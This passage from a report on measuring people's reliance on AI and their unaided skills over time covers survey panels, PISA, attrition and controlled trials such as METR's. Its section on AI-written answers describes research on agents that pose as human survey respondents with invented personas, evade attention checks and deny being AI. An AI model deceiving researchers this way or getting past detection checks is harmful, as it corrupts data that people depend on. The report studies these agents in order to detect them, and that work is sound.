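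The first round took place in most countries in 2011–12. If the OECD leaves a similar gap before the next round, it won't test adults again until about 2033. That round would show how the skills of whole populations had changed, but not when. The survey is also a repeated cross-section, so it can't show which individuals got worse.

Germany is a partial exception. People there who took the first OECD test became a separate panel with three further waves, and their households joined SOEP in 2017. According to Link and colleagues, interviewers still tried to reach 1,238 of these households in 2025. SOEP could therefore compare a person's OECD score from before chatbots with a new score and with their recent answers about AI. SOEP invited 55% of its main study's households to a face-to-face interview this year (SOEP, 2026), which would make a supervised test practical.

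The old scores alone are a weak baseline, because a person who does worse in 2027 than in 2012 may have declined before using AI, perhaps through ageing. Testing these people as soon as possible, and again a few years later, would separate most of the earlier change from any later change. A thousand households are too few for precise results on small groups, but few other studies could give researchers supervised test scores from before chatbots for people they can still find.

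For teenagers, the main record is the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which has tested 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science since 2000. Students take the test at school under supervision. About 690,000 students in 81 countries and economies took the 2022 test, nearly all of them before ChatGPT came out. By the next test, in 2025, students had been able to use chatbots for more than two years.

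### Why a lower score doesn't show an effect of AI

Average PISA scores across OECD countries were falling before chatbots could have affected them, by about 15 points in maths and 10 in reading between 2018 and 2022. School closures during the pandemic probably explain part of this, but average reading scores had been slipping since about 2012. Among adults, literacy clearly improved only in Denmark and Finland between the two rounds of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills.

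Suppose a country's reading score fell by 10 points between 2018 and 2022 and by another 10 between 2022 and 2025. If the first fall came from a long-term trend, such as teenagers reading fewer books, the trend could explain the second fall too, and AI may have had no effect. But if the first fall came from school closures, the students tested in 2025 should have done better than those tested in 2022, because they had missed less school. If the score would otherwise have risen by 5 points, something lowered it by 15, and AI might be part of it. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. A stable score after 2022 would be just as ambiguous, because AI could have cancelled out a recovery.

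PISA also tests different students each time, so the average can change because of migration or because more teenagers stay in school. Effort matters too, since the test has no consequences for students. If students have become less willing to work through a long text because a chatbot usually summarises it, their scores will fall even if they can still read as well as before. That wouldn't be deskilling, though one might still count it as a harm from AI.

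Comparing PISA scores across countries doesn't help much in isolating AI's effect, because chatbots reached most countries almost at once. Comparing students within a country is no easier, because those who use AI most may already have been doing badly, or may be more ambitious. PISA tests each student only once, so there is no earlier score with which to adjust for these differences.

These problems make it harder to explain changes in the scores, but the scores are still useful as a baseline. If 15-year-olds in 2029 read much worse than those in 2022, that would matter whatever the cause, and nobody could discover it from AI usage data. The OECD has extended the gap between rounds from three years to four and plans the next round for 2029. That round will include a new test of media and AI literacy, in which students use simulated online tools and judge the information they get. The test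 could provide some evidence of whether teenagers recognise unreliable AI output. There is no equivalent test from before chatbots, so its first baseline will date from 2029.

### Following children who grow up with AI

Most studies that follow people while they use AI have been short. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled studies of chatbot use that lasted three to twelve weeks. It calls for records of conversations over much longer periods, together with measures of how users change.

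*The AI Century Study*, from the non-profit American Institutes for Research (AIR), announces a 100-year study, starting with the first children to grow up with AI, along with their families. AIR plans to recruit them from communities across the United States with very different access to technology. It would survey and interview them at regular intervals and, where appropriate, use their education, employment and health records. The outcomes it wants to track include learning, health, work and civic life.

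The study will only observe how people use AI, which is the only realistic option over decades, since no family would let researchers decide how much AI a child may use until adulthood. But observation alone makes it hard to tell whether AI use caused an outcome. If children who use AI for most of their homework earn less at 30, the reason may be that their parents had less time to help them. Repeated measurements help, because researchers can check whether the children were already struggling before they began to use AI so much.

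Children who have always had AI can't have a score from before it. AIR could show how their development varies with AI use, but it would have to give them tests that earlier children also took to show whether the whole generation differs from earlier ones. Its description doesn't name any tests or give a sample size. School records would contain exam results, but exams change, and some coursework marks will partly reflect what AI wrote.

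AIR had not reported any data by August 2026 and still described data collection as a future step. In May, it was advertising for someone to run the study (*Project Director, AI Century Study*, 2026). That leaves time to include supervised tests and a measure of deference in the first wave. With each year of delay, the first children will be older, and more used to AI, when AIR first measures them.

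Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) proposes a kind of growth chart for thinking. Since 1977, doctors in the United States have compared children's height and weight with the norms for their age. A child who grows slowly isn't necessarily ill, but the doctor knows to look for a cause. Unlike deskilling, which is the loss of skills a person already has, "cognitive stunting" would mean that a child who relies on AI too much gets too little practice in effortful thinking and never fully develops certain skills.

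Brookings suggests that Congress look into how to define and track this, and discusses some existing tools. The NIH Toolbox, a set of tests from the US National Institutes of Health, has norms for ages 7 to over 85, with companion tests for ages 3 to 6. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study follows more than 10,000 young people whom it recruited at age 9 or 10 between 2016 and 2018. Most were teenagers when ChatGPT appeared, so the study can't show what happens to a child who has AI from age 6. But their early scores show how well 9-year-olds did without chatbots, and researchers could give the same tests to 9-year-olds now.

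The proposal is strongest on measurement. Doctors could use a chart without agreeing about AI, just as they can notice that a child has stopped growing before they know why. The term "stunting" is less helpful because it builds the cause into the definition. A child may score low because of poor sleep, illness or a bad school, and Brookings asks how to account for sleep, exercise and social media. General tests of memory and attention may also miss the skills most at risk. A teenager could do well on all of them and still be unable to plan an essay, because a chatbot had always done that part. It would be better to record skill and AI use separately, and to use "stunting" only when evidence connects them.

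### Which indicators the sources cover

The table compares these sources with some from earlier sections. An empty cell means that the published descriptions and questions mention no such measure.

| Source | Same people followed? | AI use or attitudes | Deference | Trust calibration | Unaided skill | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Some | Yes | | | | |
| Gallup | Some | Yes | | | | |
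| Real-Time Population Survey | Not by design | Yes, by task | | | | Partly |
| SOEP | Yes | Yes | | | Old scores for some members | |
| LISS panel | Yes | Yes, for health | | | | |
| GESIS Panel | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| NEPS | Yes | Planned | | | Yes | |
| Tübingen panel | Yes, until July 2025 | Yes | | | | Willingness and self-reports |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos surveys | No | Yes | | | | Self-reports |
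| Company usage data | Sometimes | Use only | | | | Partly |
| Norwegian colonoscopy data | Yes | | | | Yes | |
| Survey of Adult Skills, 2022–23 | No | | | | Yes | |
| PISA, 2022 | No | | | | Yes | |

Nine of the 13 sources already record AI use or attitudes, and none records deference or calibration. The OECD has tested unaided skill in hundreds of thousands of people, with better samples than most surveys of AI use have. No source links skill to AI use, because the OECD's skill scores from 2022 come without any record of chatbot use and the surveys of AI use have no skill scores. Delegation is partly covered, since the existing data show which tasks involve AI but seldom whether anyone checked the result.

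Adding measures of deference and calibration to an existing panel would cost much less than starting a new one. Ten questions with stored AI answers would fit into an online survey and could measure both, at least for a large group. But survey time is limited in every wave, and a test that includes deliberately wrong advice is harder to get approved than another question about attitudes.

Age coverage is also uneven. The Real-Time Population Survey stops at 64 and the Survey of Adult Skills at 65. Gallup's figures exclude retirees and others without jobs. The Pew surveys and the household panels do include older adults, but there is little evidence of how well they judge AI advice, even though many of them face important medical and financial decisions. The German health insurer Barmer has repeatedly surveyed about 2,000 people aged 14 to 17 about their knowledge and use of AI. The table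 has no source for children under 10.

Most of the detailed evidence about AI use comes from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. Some other countries have begun adding questions to official surveys. Austria, for example, included an AI module in its survey of internet use (Peterbauer and Kropfreiter, 2024, *MZ-Zusatzfragen zur Internetnutzung*). The skill tests cover many more countries, but India took part in neither PISA 2022 nor the latest adult survey, and Morocco was the only African country in PISA 2022. For most of the world's people, these sources can't show how much they relied on AI in 2026 or what they could do without it.

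## Keeping measurements comparable as AI and respondents change

A country that began to measure deference in 2027 could still misread its own figures in 2030, because the AI would have changed too. Suppose people follow AI advice 90% of the time when it is correct and 60% of the time when it is wrong. How often they follow it overall also depends on how often it is correct:

overall following rate = accuracy × rate for correct advice + (1 − accuracy) × rate for wrong advice

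If people follow 90% of an AI's correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice, the overall rate at which they follow advice depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right 70% of the time, the overall rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. If it is right 90% of the time, the rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. A newspaper could report this increase as people becoming more deferential, although they treat correct and wrong advice the same as before.

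Now suppose people do change, and by 2030 they follow wrong advice 80% of the time. With the more accurate AI, the overall rate is then 89%, a rise of 8 points. How those points are split between the change in people and the change in accuracy depends on which is counted first. The first accounts for 6 points and the second for 2. Researchers should therefore publish the AI's accuracy and the rates at which people follow correct and wrong advice, so that readers can calculate the split either way.

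Those three numbers also show how often people accept wrong advice, which can't be worked out from the overall rate alone. They do so in 18 of every 100 cases in 2027 (0.3 × 60%) and in 8 of every 100 in 2030 (0.1 × 80%). People have become worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but they accept fewer of them because the AI makes fewer.

### Frozen and current advice

Researchers can track changes in both AI and respondents by using two sets of advice in every wave. The frozen set keeps the same questions and AI answers, so any change in how often participants follow the advice must come from the participants. The current-system set uses the same questions each time but takes the answers from an AI system that people use that year, so its results reflect changes in both the participants and the AI.

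| Following of wrong advice, frozen set | Following of wrong advice, current set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Rises | The AI's mistakes have become more convincing |
| Rises | Rises equally | People have become less critical |
| Rises | No change | People have become less critical, but the AI's mistakes are easier to spot |

A frozen set goes out of date, however. A drug dose that was right in 2027 may be wrong by 2031, so experts have to mark the answers again before each wave and drop any whose status has changed. If chatbots' writing style changes, participants may also reject the old answers because they look dated, and researchers would mistake this for better judgement. Some questions will also leak, because participants discuss them online and later chatbots can find the discussion.

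Researchers can slow the ageing of a question set by replacing a few questions at a time. Suppose participants follow wrong advice 60% of the time on a set of 40 questions in 2027. In 2029, the researchers keep 30 questions and replace 10. Participants follow wrong advice 60% of the time on the old questions and 72% on the new ones, or 63% overall. Since the rate on the old questions is the same, people haven't changed, and the overall rate rose because the new advice is more persuasive. From then on, researchers should compare results on the new questions only with the 2029 result for those questions.

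After several replacements, none of the original questions would remain, and small errors in each comparison would add up. It is worth keeping perhaps ten questions permanently and never publishing them, even if they start to look dated.

### Questions that keep their wording but not their meaning

Surveys also need a fixed set of anchor questions, with the same wording, answer options and place in the questionnaire in every wave. A question about AI scandals can affect the answer to the next one, so new questions should come after the anchors.

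As with questions about trust in AI, the meaning of a question can change even if its wording doesn't. In all six waves of its American panel, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen measured how comfortable people were with delegating different types of task to AI. The scale's internal consistency, or how closely answers to its questions go together, rose from 0.82 to 0.87. These values are good, but they don't show that respondents understood "delegating" the same way in the last wave as in the first.

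The usual check is a test of measurement invariance, which compares people who have the same overall score in different waves. Suppose a scale covers email, travel and money, and people with the same middling overall score rate their comfort with delegating email at 3 out of 5 in 2027 and 4 in 2030. Comfort with delegating email has risen relative to the other tasks, so researchers should leave the email question out of the trend or adjust for the shift. The test can't detect a change that affects every question equally, because it only compares the questions with one another.

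Open questions, like Pew Research Center's about the first type of AI that comes to mind, can help keep measurements comparable. In autumn 2025, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, asked 3,242 Americans for up to five words or phrases they associated with "artificial intelligence", then asked them to rate their trust in AI and their use of it. Repeating these questions would let researchers see whether people's trust changed along with what they picture as AI.

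Even a question that keeps its meaning can miss a change in behaviour. Ru describes a person who discovers a serious AI error and keeps using AI just as often, but now checks the sources and compares the answer with other evidence before deciding. A question about how often people use AI would not detect this change.

### Running old and new methods together

Researchers sometimes have to change a method because it no longer covers what people do. Anthropic said it changed its method in its June 2026 usage report because Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks for agents, which chat transcripts don't fully capture. Each earlier report used a sample from about a week, such as 5 to 12 February for the report published in March (Anthropic, 2026). The company now samples some conversations every day.

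The new method is better because usage varies over time. Personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, and questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax. The February week was also unusual because it coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which some users were presumably trying out.

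A comparison between the February week and the following spring mixes a change in behaviour with a change in sampling. The June report also groups chats with sessions in Cowork, one of the products behind the growth in long tasks, and introduces a classifier that sorts Claude's outputs into more than 30 categories. The classifier's results start a new series, which Anthropic could extend backwards only by running the classifier on older conversations. The measuring instrument also changes if Anthropic has a new version of Claude classify the transcripts.

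The remedy is to run the old and new methods on the same period before switching. This table gives invented results, all from one month, for the share of conversations in which users hand over a task with little back-and-forth.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One-week sample | 32% | 36% |
| Daily sample | 30% | 34% |

Joining the old series (32%) to the new one (34%) would show a 2-point rise caused only by the change in method. The new classifier adds 4 points and the daily sample removes 2. If the new method later gives 40%, the old one would probably have given about 38%.

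That correction holds only while people use Claude for a similar mix of things. The two classifiers might agree about translation but disagree about programming, and then the correction would grow as programming's share of use grew. So researchers should publish the overlap separately for each subject, and repeat it for several months if they can. In a survey, they can ask a random half of the respondents the old question and the other half the new one.

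### Losing people

Measuring the same people repeatedly avoids some of these problems, but participants drop out. The Tübingen panel started with 1,007 participants and, by one count, had 434 in its sixth wave. That is equivalent to losing about 15% of the remaining participants between each wave and the next.

The losses were not that steady. Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, an unfinished draft, gives the size of every wave.

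| Wave | Participants | Change since the previous wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,007 | |
| 2 | 768 | −24% |
| 3 | 658 | −14% |
| 4 | 611 | −7% |
| 5 | 564 | −8% |
| 6 | 514 | −9% |

The draft has 514 people in the last wave instead of 434. The lower figure may count only people who answered every wave, or it may exclude some answers for poor quality. Either way, most of the loss came early. To have 1,000 people in a tenth wave, a researcher who assumed a steady rate of loss from 1,007 to 514 would recruit about 3,400. If later losses stayed near 8% per wave, about 2,700 would be enough. These waves were two months apart, and a panel with yearly waves might lose more people each time.

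To keep respondents in the study, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien raised the pay by 50 cents an hour with each survey and promised a $10 bonus to anyone who completed all six, according to its *AI Trends Wave2 Survey*.

The people who stayed differed somewhat from those who left. The average age rose from 38.7 to 40.4 over ten months. According to Henestrosa's draft, participants gave their age only in the first wave, so none of this rise comes from birthdays, and younger people must have been more likely to leave. Average education also fell slightly.

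Dropout can make reliance appear to change even when nobody's behavior has. Suppose a panel starts with 500 heavy AI users, who accept 70% of wrong advice, and 500 light users, who accept 40%. The average is 55%. If 100 heavy users and 300 light users leave, the average among the remaining 600 is 60%. Researchers can correct this by weighting each remaining light user as 2.5 people and each remaining heavy user as 1.25. That brings the average back to 55%, provided that the light users who stayed resemble those who left. Researchers can't fully check this, but the answers people gave before leaving offer some clues.

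### Adding people and testing them again

A refreshment sample is a group of new people who join a panel in a later wave. It makes up for dropout and brings in people who were too young at the start. Researchers have to record who is new and report their results separately. Otherwise, as in the study by Hümmer and colleagues, readers can't tell whether people changed or different people took part.

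New members also help show how much the testing itself has changed the old ones. Suppose panel members accept 60% of wrong advice in 2027 and 45% in 2029, while people who join in 2029 accept 55%. Only 5 points of the 15-point drop look like a change in the population. The other 10 could come from practice with the test or from careless people dropping out. Researchers can tell these apart by checking how the remaining members scored in 2027. If their 2027 average was also 60%, selective dropout probably isn't the reason.

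Ethically, researchers should tell participants afterwards which advice was false, but this teaches participants to be suspicious next time. Waiting until the panel ends would leave some of them with false beliefs for years, which is hard to defend if the questions concern health. It seems better to tell people promptly, give them different questions from the stored set in each wave, and compare them with newcomers to estimate how much returning participants have learned.

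Recording how people use AI may also change what they do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may talk to a chatbot differently if they know researchers are logging their conversations.

### Age, year and generation

Even a large panel that regularly adds new members can't fully separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth cohort (people born at about the same time). The example below uses invented figures for the share of wrong advice that people accept.

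| | 2027 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 25-year-olds | 50% | 60% |
| 35-year-olds | 50% | 60% |

Two explanations would produce the same table. Everyone may have become more accepting by 1 point a year, whatever their age. Or people may become more accepting by 1 point with every year of age, while each birth cohort is also 1 point more accepting than the one born a year earlier. In the second case, the 35-year-olds in 2027 would be 10 points higher than the 25-year-olds because of their age and 10 points lower because they were born earlier, so the two groups would have the same score.

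More data of this kind wouldn't help, because a person's age is always the year minus their year of birth. Sudden changes are easier to interpret. If acceptance jumps in every age group within months of a new product's release, neither ageing nor gradual generational change explains it well. Researchers can also ask when each person began to use AI regularly. Year of birth is often just a rough substitute for that, because people born in the same year start at different ages.

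### Answers written by AI

These measurements assume that the respondents are people answering for themselves. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could take online surveys. It had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and could type at a human pace with occasional mistakes. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of questions that check whether a respondent is paying attention. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US constitution exactly, the agent usually declined to try. Running it cost about 5 cents per survey, and a typical survey paid $1.50.

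For speed, Westwood generated most of the answers without sending them through a survey page. The tests therefore show that AI can write plausible answers, but they are weaker evidence of whether a survey company would notice the AI. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) similarly object that an agent would also have to open an account, pass identity checks and build up a believable history over many surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their objection is sound, although one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it.

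Measurements have since shown that the extent of AI-agent responding depends heavily on the survey platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person, to see how often real humans fail. The five best tests flagged 2.4% of these people. On seven online platforms, the same tests flagged between 6% of respondents (Prolific) and 41% (Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking new customers in July 2026). The difference between the Prolific and in-person rates could be due to chance.

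Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged an even smaller share, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool. A flagged respondent may also be a person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how an investigation found that apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and were answering for money.

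So fully automated answers were probably rare on the better platforms in 2026, but it is less clear how long that will last. Zhang and colleagues gave one expert full knowledge of their five tests, and the expert built an agent that the tests never caught, although it didn't attempt one of them. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 that participants earned. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find this "not very reassuring" because agents are getting cheaper so fast. Rilla and colleagues have already run agents on their own computer for little more than the price of electricity. All nine agents they tried failed at least one check, but the researchers had made no special effort to evade detection.

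Surveys have some protection when AI agents are honest about being AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. But when Rilla and colleagues told their agents to pose as humans, only one of the nine regularly admitted to using AI.

People who get help from a chatbot may be a bigger problem for a baseline of reliance than agents that work alone. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss such people. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but a test of unaided skill isn't reliable if many participants get help.

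An increase in cheating with AI survey agents can also look like an improvement in people's judgement. If people accept 60% of wrong advice and agents accept 10%, the measured acceptance rate falls from 57% to 50% as agents go from 6% to 20% of the sample.

Deleting every suspicious response creates a different error, because it removes people who delegated the survey to AI, which is itself a form of reliance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, respondents who failed the detection tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did. Some of those ratings presumably came from the AI, and some from people who approve of the practice. Researchers should keep flagged responses in a separate file and report results with and without them. They will also have to update their detection tests, since people who build AI agents can learn how to get them past known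 tests. Each update changes who is excluded, so researchers should run the old and new tests together for one wave, as with any other change of method.

### The cost of supervision

For important research, Westwood recommends returning to more controlled methods, such as recruiting people by home address or interviewing them face to face. The cost varies widely by country and by how far interviewers travel. The table assumes that staff cost $35 an hour and that each home visit takes three staff hours, including travel and missed appointments.

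| Half-hour test | Assumed cost per person | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Online, unsupervised | $8 | $8,000 |
| Online, with a supervisor on video | $50 | $50,000 |
| At home, with an interviewer | $160 | $160,000 |

Video supervision is a compromise because the camera may not show a phone beside the keyboard. Visiting a random 200 of the 1,000 people at home and testing the rest online would be cheaper, at about $38,000 on these assumptions.

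Researchers can use the supervised group to check how far to trust the online scores. Suppose the online average on a skill test rises from 62 in 2027 to 70 in 2030, while the supervised average falls from 60 to 55. Without the home visits, researchers would report that people had improved. People may try harder or get nervous with an interviewer in the room, which could explain part of the gap in any one year but wouldn't easily explain why it grew from 2 points to 15. Skill tests need more supervision than questions about deference and trust, so most of the money for supervision should go to skill tests.

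### What to archive

To correct mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, later researchers will need the raw answers as well as the scores. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* is a good model. It lists all six questionnaires, a file of answers for each wave, a codebook that explains every variable, and the programs that anonymised and cleaned the data. It also records which version of the code produced the processed files. Such detail helps readers catch errors. For example, one line of the documentation gives the end of the sixth wave as July 2026, a year too late, but the summary at the top gives July 2025.

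A study that gives participants AI advice should also keep every prompt, the exact model version and settings, and the code that scored the answers. If an AI model scored the answers, the study should keep that model's version and instructions too, and a sample of answers scored by humans. A later team can then run a newer model on the same sample and see how differently it scores.

Researchers shouldn't count on a model remaining available, because the company that runs it decides how long to keep it, as Jones and colleagues found with GPT-4.5. The safest choice is to include at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Rilla and colleagues ran three on a single powerful desktop computer, so even a small research group could store a working copy together with the software around it. An open-weight model may not be the one that most people use, so it makes sense to test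 a popular one as well.

Chat records can also be lost, because users delete them and each company sets its own limit on how long it keeps them. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers had to use rated conversations for their year-long trend. Mitchell and colleagues point out that private companies own most long-term records of how people use chatbots, but that more projects now let users donate their own chats. A panel could ask its members to donate their chats at every wave, before the records are deleted.

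### Consent and privacy

An archive can't keep everything, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and relatives who never agreed to take part in a study. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such conversations can reveal more than the participant consented to share, even after researchers have removed the names.

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by asking for permissions in the first wave. They can ask separately for permission to store the full text of chats, to link it to test scores, to have future AI models classify it again, and to let other teams use it. Someone who refuses to share chats could still take the deference test. The full text could stay on a secure server, where outside researchers submit their code and receive only totals. The archive should record how many participants later withdraw and have their data deleted, because these deletions will slightly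 change the results when someone repeats an old analysis.

For sensitive questions, Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before anyone collects it. In a simple version, each person privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Suppose 40% say yes to "Did you let AI make a decision that you now regret?" About 25% of all participants will have said yes because of their coin tosses, so the other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, and the true share is about 30%. Since any yes may be due to chance, researchers can't be certain what is true of the person who gave it. They also can't tell whether a particular person changed between waves, so the method suits population trends better than panels.

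Stricter identity checks can also drive respondents away. Tchernichovski and Jacoby observe that every additional check adds surveillance, and that undocumented workers and political minorities are among the people most likely to refuse. If a panel introduced face scans in 2029 to keep AI agents out, it could lose many of these people in the same survey wave. The panel would keep some of them by offering a supervised session at a local library, where staff can see that a person is present without storing a scan.

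## Comparison groups and sample sizes

Suppose researchers use comparable measurements and find that the share of nurses who miss a dosing error in a test without AI rose from 30% in 2027 to 35% in 2030. The baseline shows that nurses did worse, but not why. AI may have weakened their skills, or hospitals may have hired less experienced staff. A comparison group would help, as in the Facebook study. If the rate also rose from 30% to 34% at similar hospitals without AI, AI probably accounts for only about 1 of the 5 points.

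As AI spreads, a comparison group without it becomes smaller and less typical. The last hospitals without AI may be the poorest, or those whose managers distrust it most. Their nurses may also use chatbots on their own phones, which would make the two groups more alike than they appear. Random assignment would make the groups similar at the start, but it requires people who are willing to work without AI, and researchers have already had trouble finding programmers who are.

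### METR's second trial

METR ran into this problem when it tried to update its early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers chose more than 800 tasks to work on and, as before, had to submit each one before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

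With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but METR was more worried about the people and tasks missing from the data.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

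Holding back tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it cuts the total by 20%, from 100 hours to 80. If the developer holds back 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a cut of only 12.5%, from 80 hours to 70.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, so developers' growing attachment to AI probably doesn't explain all the refusals. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one,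 but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

This kind of selection had already started in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Because METR published its data, a blogger could check how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speedup of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the data was missing and resembled the cases where AI had helped most, which raised the estimate to 20%. This is a useful rough figure, but some missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted, such as a task that takes 2 hours with AI and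 20 without.

### What METR tried next

METR's later work mostly avoids asking people to go without AI. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in 8, a 1.8-fold speedup. This design prevented participants from holding back tasks and did not require anyone to give up AI, but it measures only how much more one model helps than another. A long series of such comparisons could track improvement from model to model, but would not show what people could do without AI.

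METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI had made their work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. For March 2025, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although METR's first trial had measured a slowdown at about that time. The survey covered different people, and this estimate was of value instead of speed, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR hopes to survey the same people again to compare their forecast for March 2027 (2.5 times) with what they report then.

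The gain in value from AI can differ from the gain in speed because AI changes which tasks people choose. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for code, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pieces of code. The old tasks would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a productivity gain of 33%. The new tasks take 8 hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. A baseline should therefore list the tasks people do now, so that later researchers can compare them with the new ones.

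### Designs that still work

Four other designs can provide a comparison when few people avoid AI altogether.

| Design | What chance decides | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Who goes without AI for a short period, or when | How current users manage when they lose AI for a while |
| Staggered introduction | Which workplaces get an AI tool first | The effect of having access to the tool |
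| Encouragement | Who gets a free subscription, training or reminders | The effect of AI on people who use it only because of the encouragement |
| Comparison by intensity | Nothing | How heavy users differ from light users |

Withdrawal studies work well when nearly everyone uses AI, because they don't need non-users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and there was no clear difference in how long they worked. The one-day comparison was a good choice because both groups had agreed to give up AI before they knew for how long.

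The participants were still unusual. The researchers screened 7,900 users and 1,250 qualified, in part by being willing to go without AI for $40 a week. Many people whose work depends on AI would refuse that offer. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. METR suggests making the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

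Pay also affected who stayed in the study. Participants who went without AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, and 86% of them completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others, who earned $5.71. As far as the researchers could tell, 81% of the two-week participants who finished had kept to the rules. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for new ChatGPT messages from any device, but participants could have used a different chatbot on a phone.

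### Disruption and skill

In the University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, led by Junho Park, participants go through four phases in about two weeks. They use AI normally, then with a block they can bypass, then not at all, and then normally again. They answer short questions three times a day and visit the laboratory five times for 60 to 75 minutes of thinking tasks, while sensors record their brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. The study has finished recruiting.

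The phase with a weak block is the most original part. It could show which tasks people care about enough to get around an obstacle, whereas a complete block shows only what happens when they have no choice. The main weakness is that everyone seems to go through the phases in the same order, so if participants do better at the thinking tasks in the third phase, they may have just had more practice. The return to normal use helps a little, because an effect of losing AI should reverse when AI comes back, while gains from practice should not.

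A clear drop during the third phase would not show that AI had weakened anyone's skill. Tomas, an invented translator, translated 10 pages a day before he had AI and translates 20 with it. On his first day without AI, he translates only 6, because he is annoyed and has to find his old dictionaries and set up his files differently. After two weeks he is back to 9. A researcher who tested him only on the first day would count a loss of 4 pages, most of it caused by the disruption.

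The 3 pages that Tomas regained may not all be due to disruption wearing off either, because he also had two weeks of practice at working without AI. One way to separate the two effects is to give him a short translation test on the first day, with everything he needs on the desk. If he does as well as he did before he had AI, he has kept the skill but lost his routine. Researchers should also pay for correct answers, since Liu and colleagues found that people who had just lost AI gave up sooner.

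A diary can help identify what the loss of AI disrupts. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers in South Korea went without language models for four days and wrote an entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The analysis covered only 10 people, all chosen because they depended heavily on these tools, so it can't show how common such urges are. Similar entries from a larger study would show which tasks losing AI interrupted.

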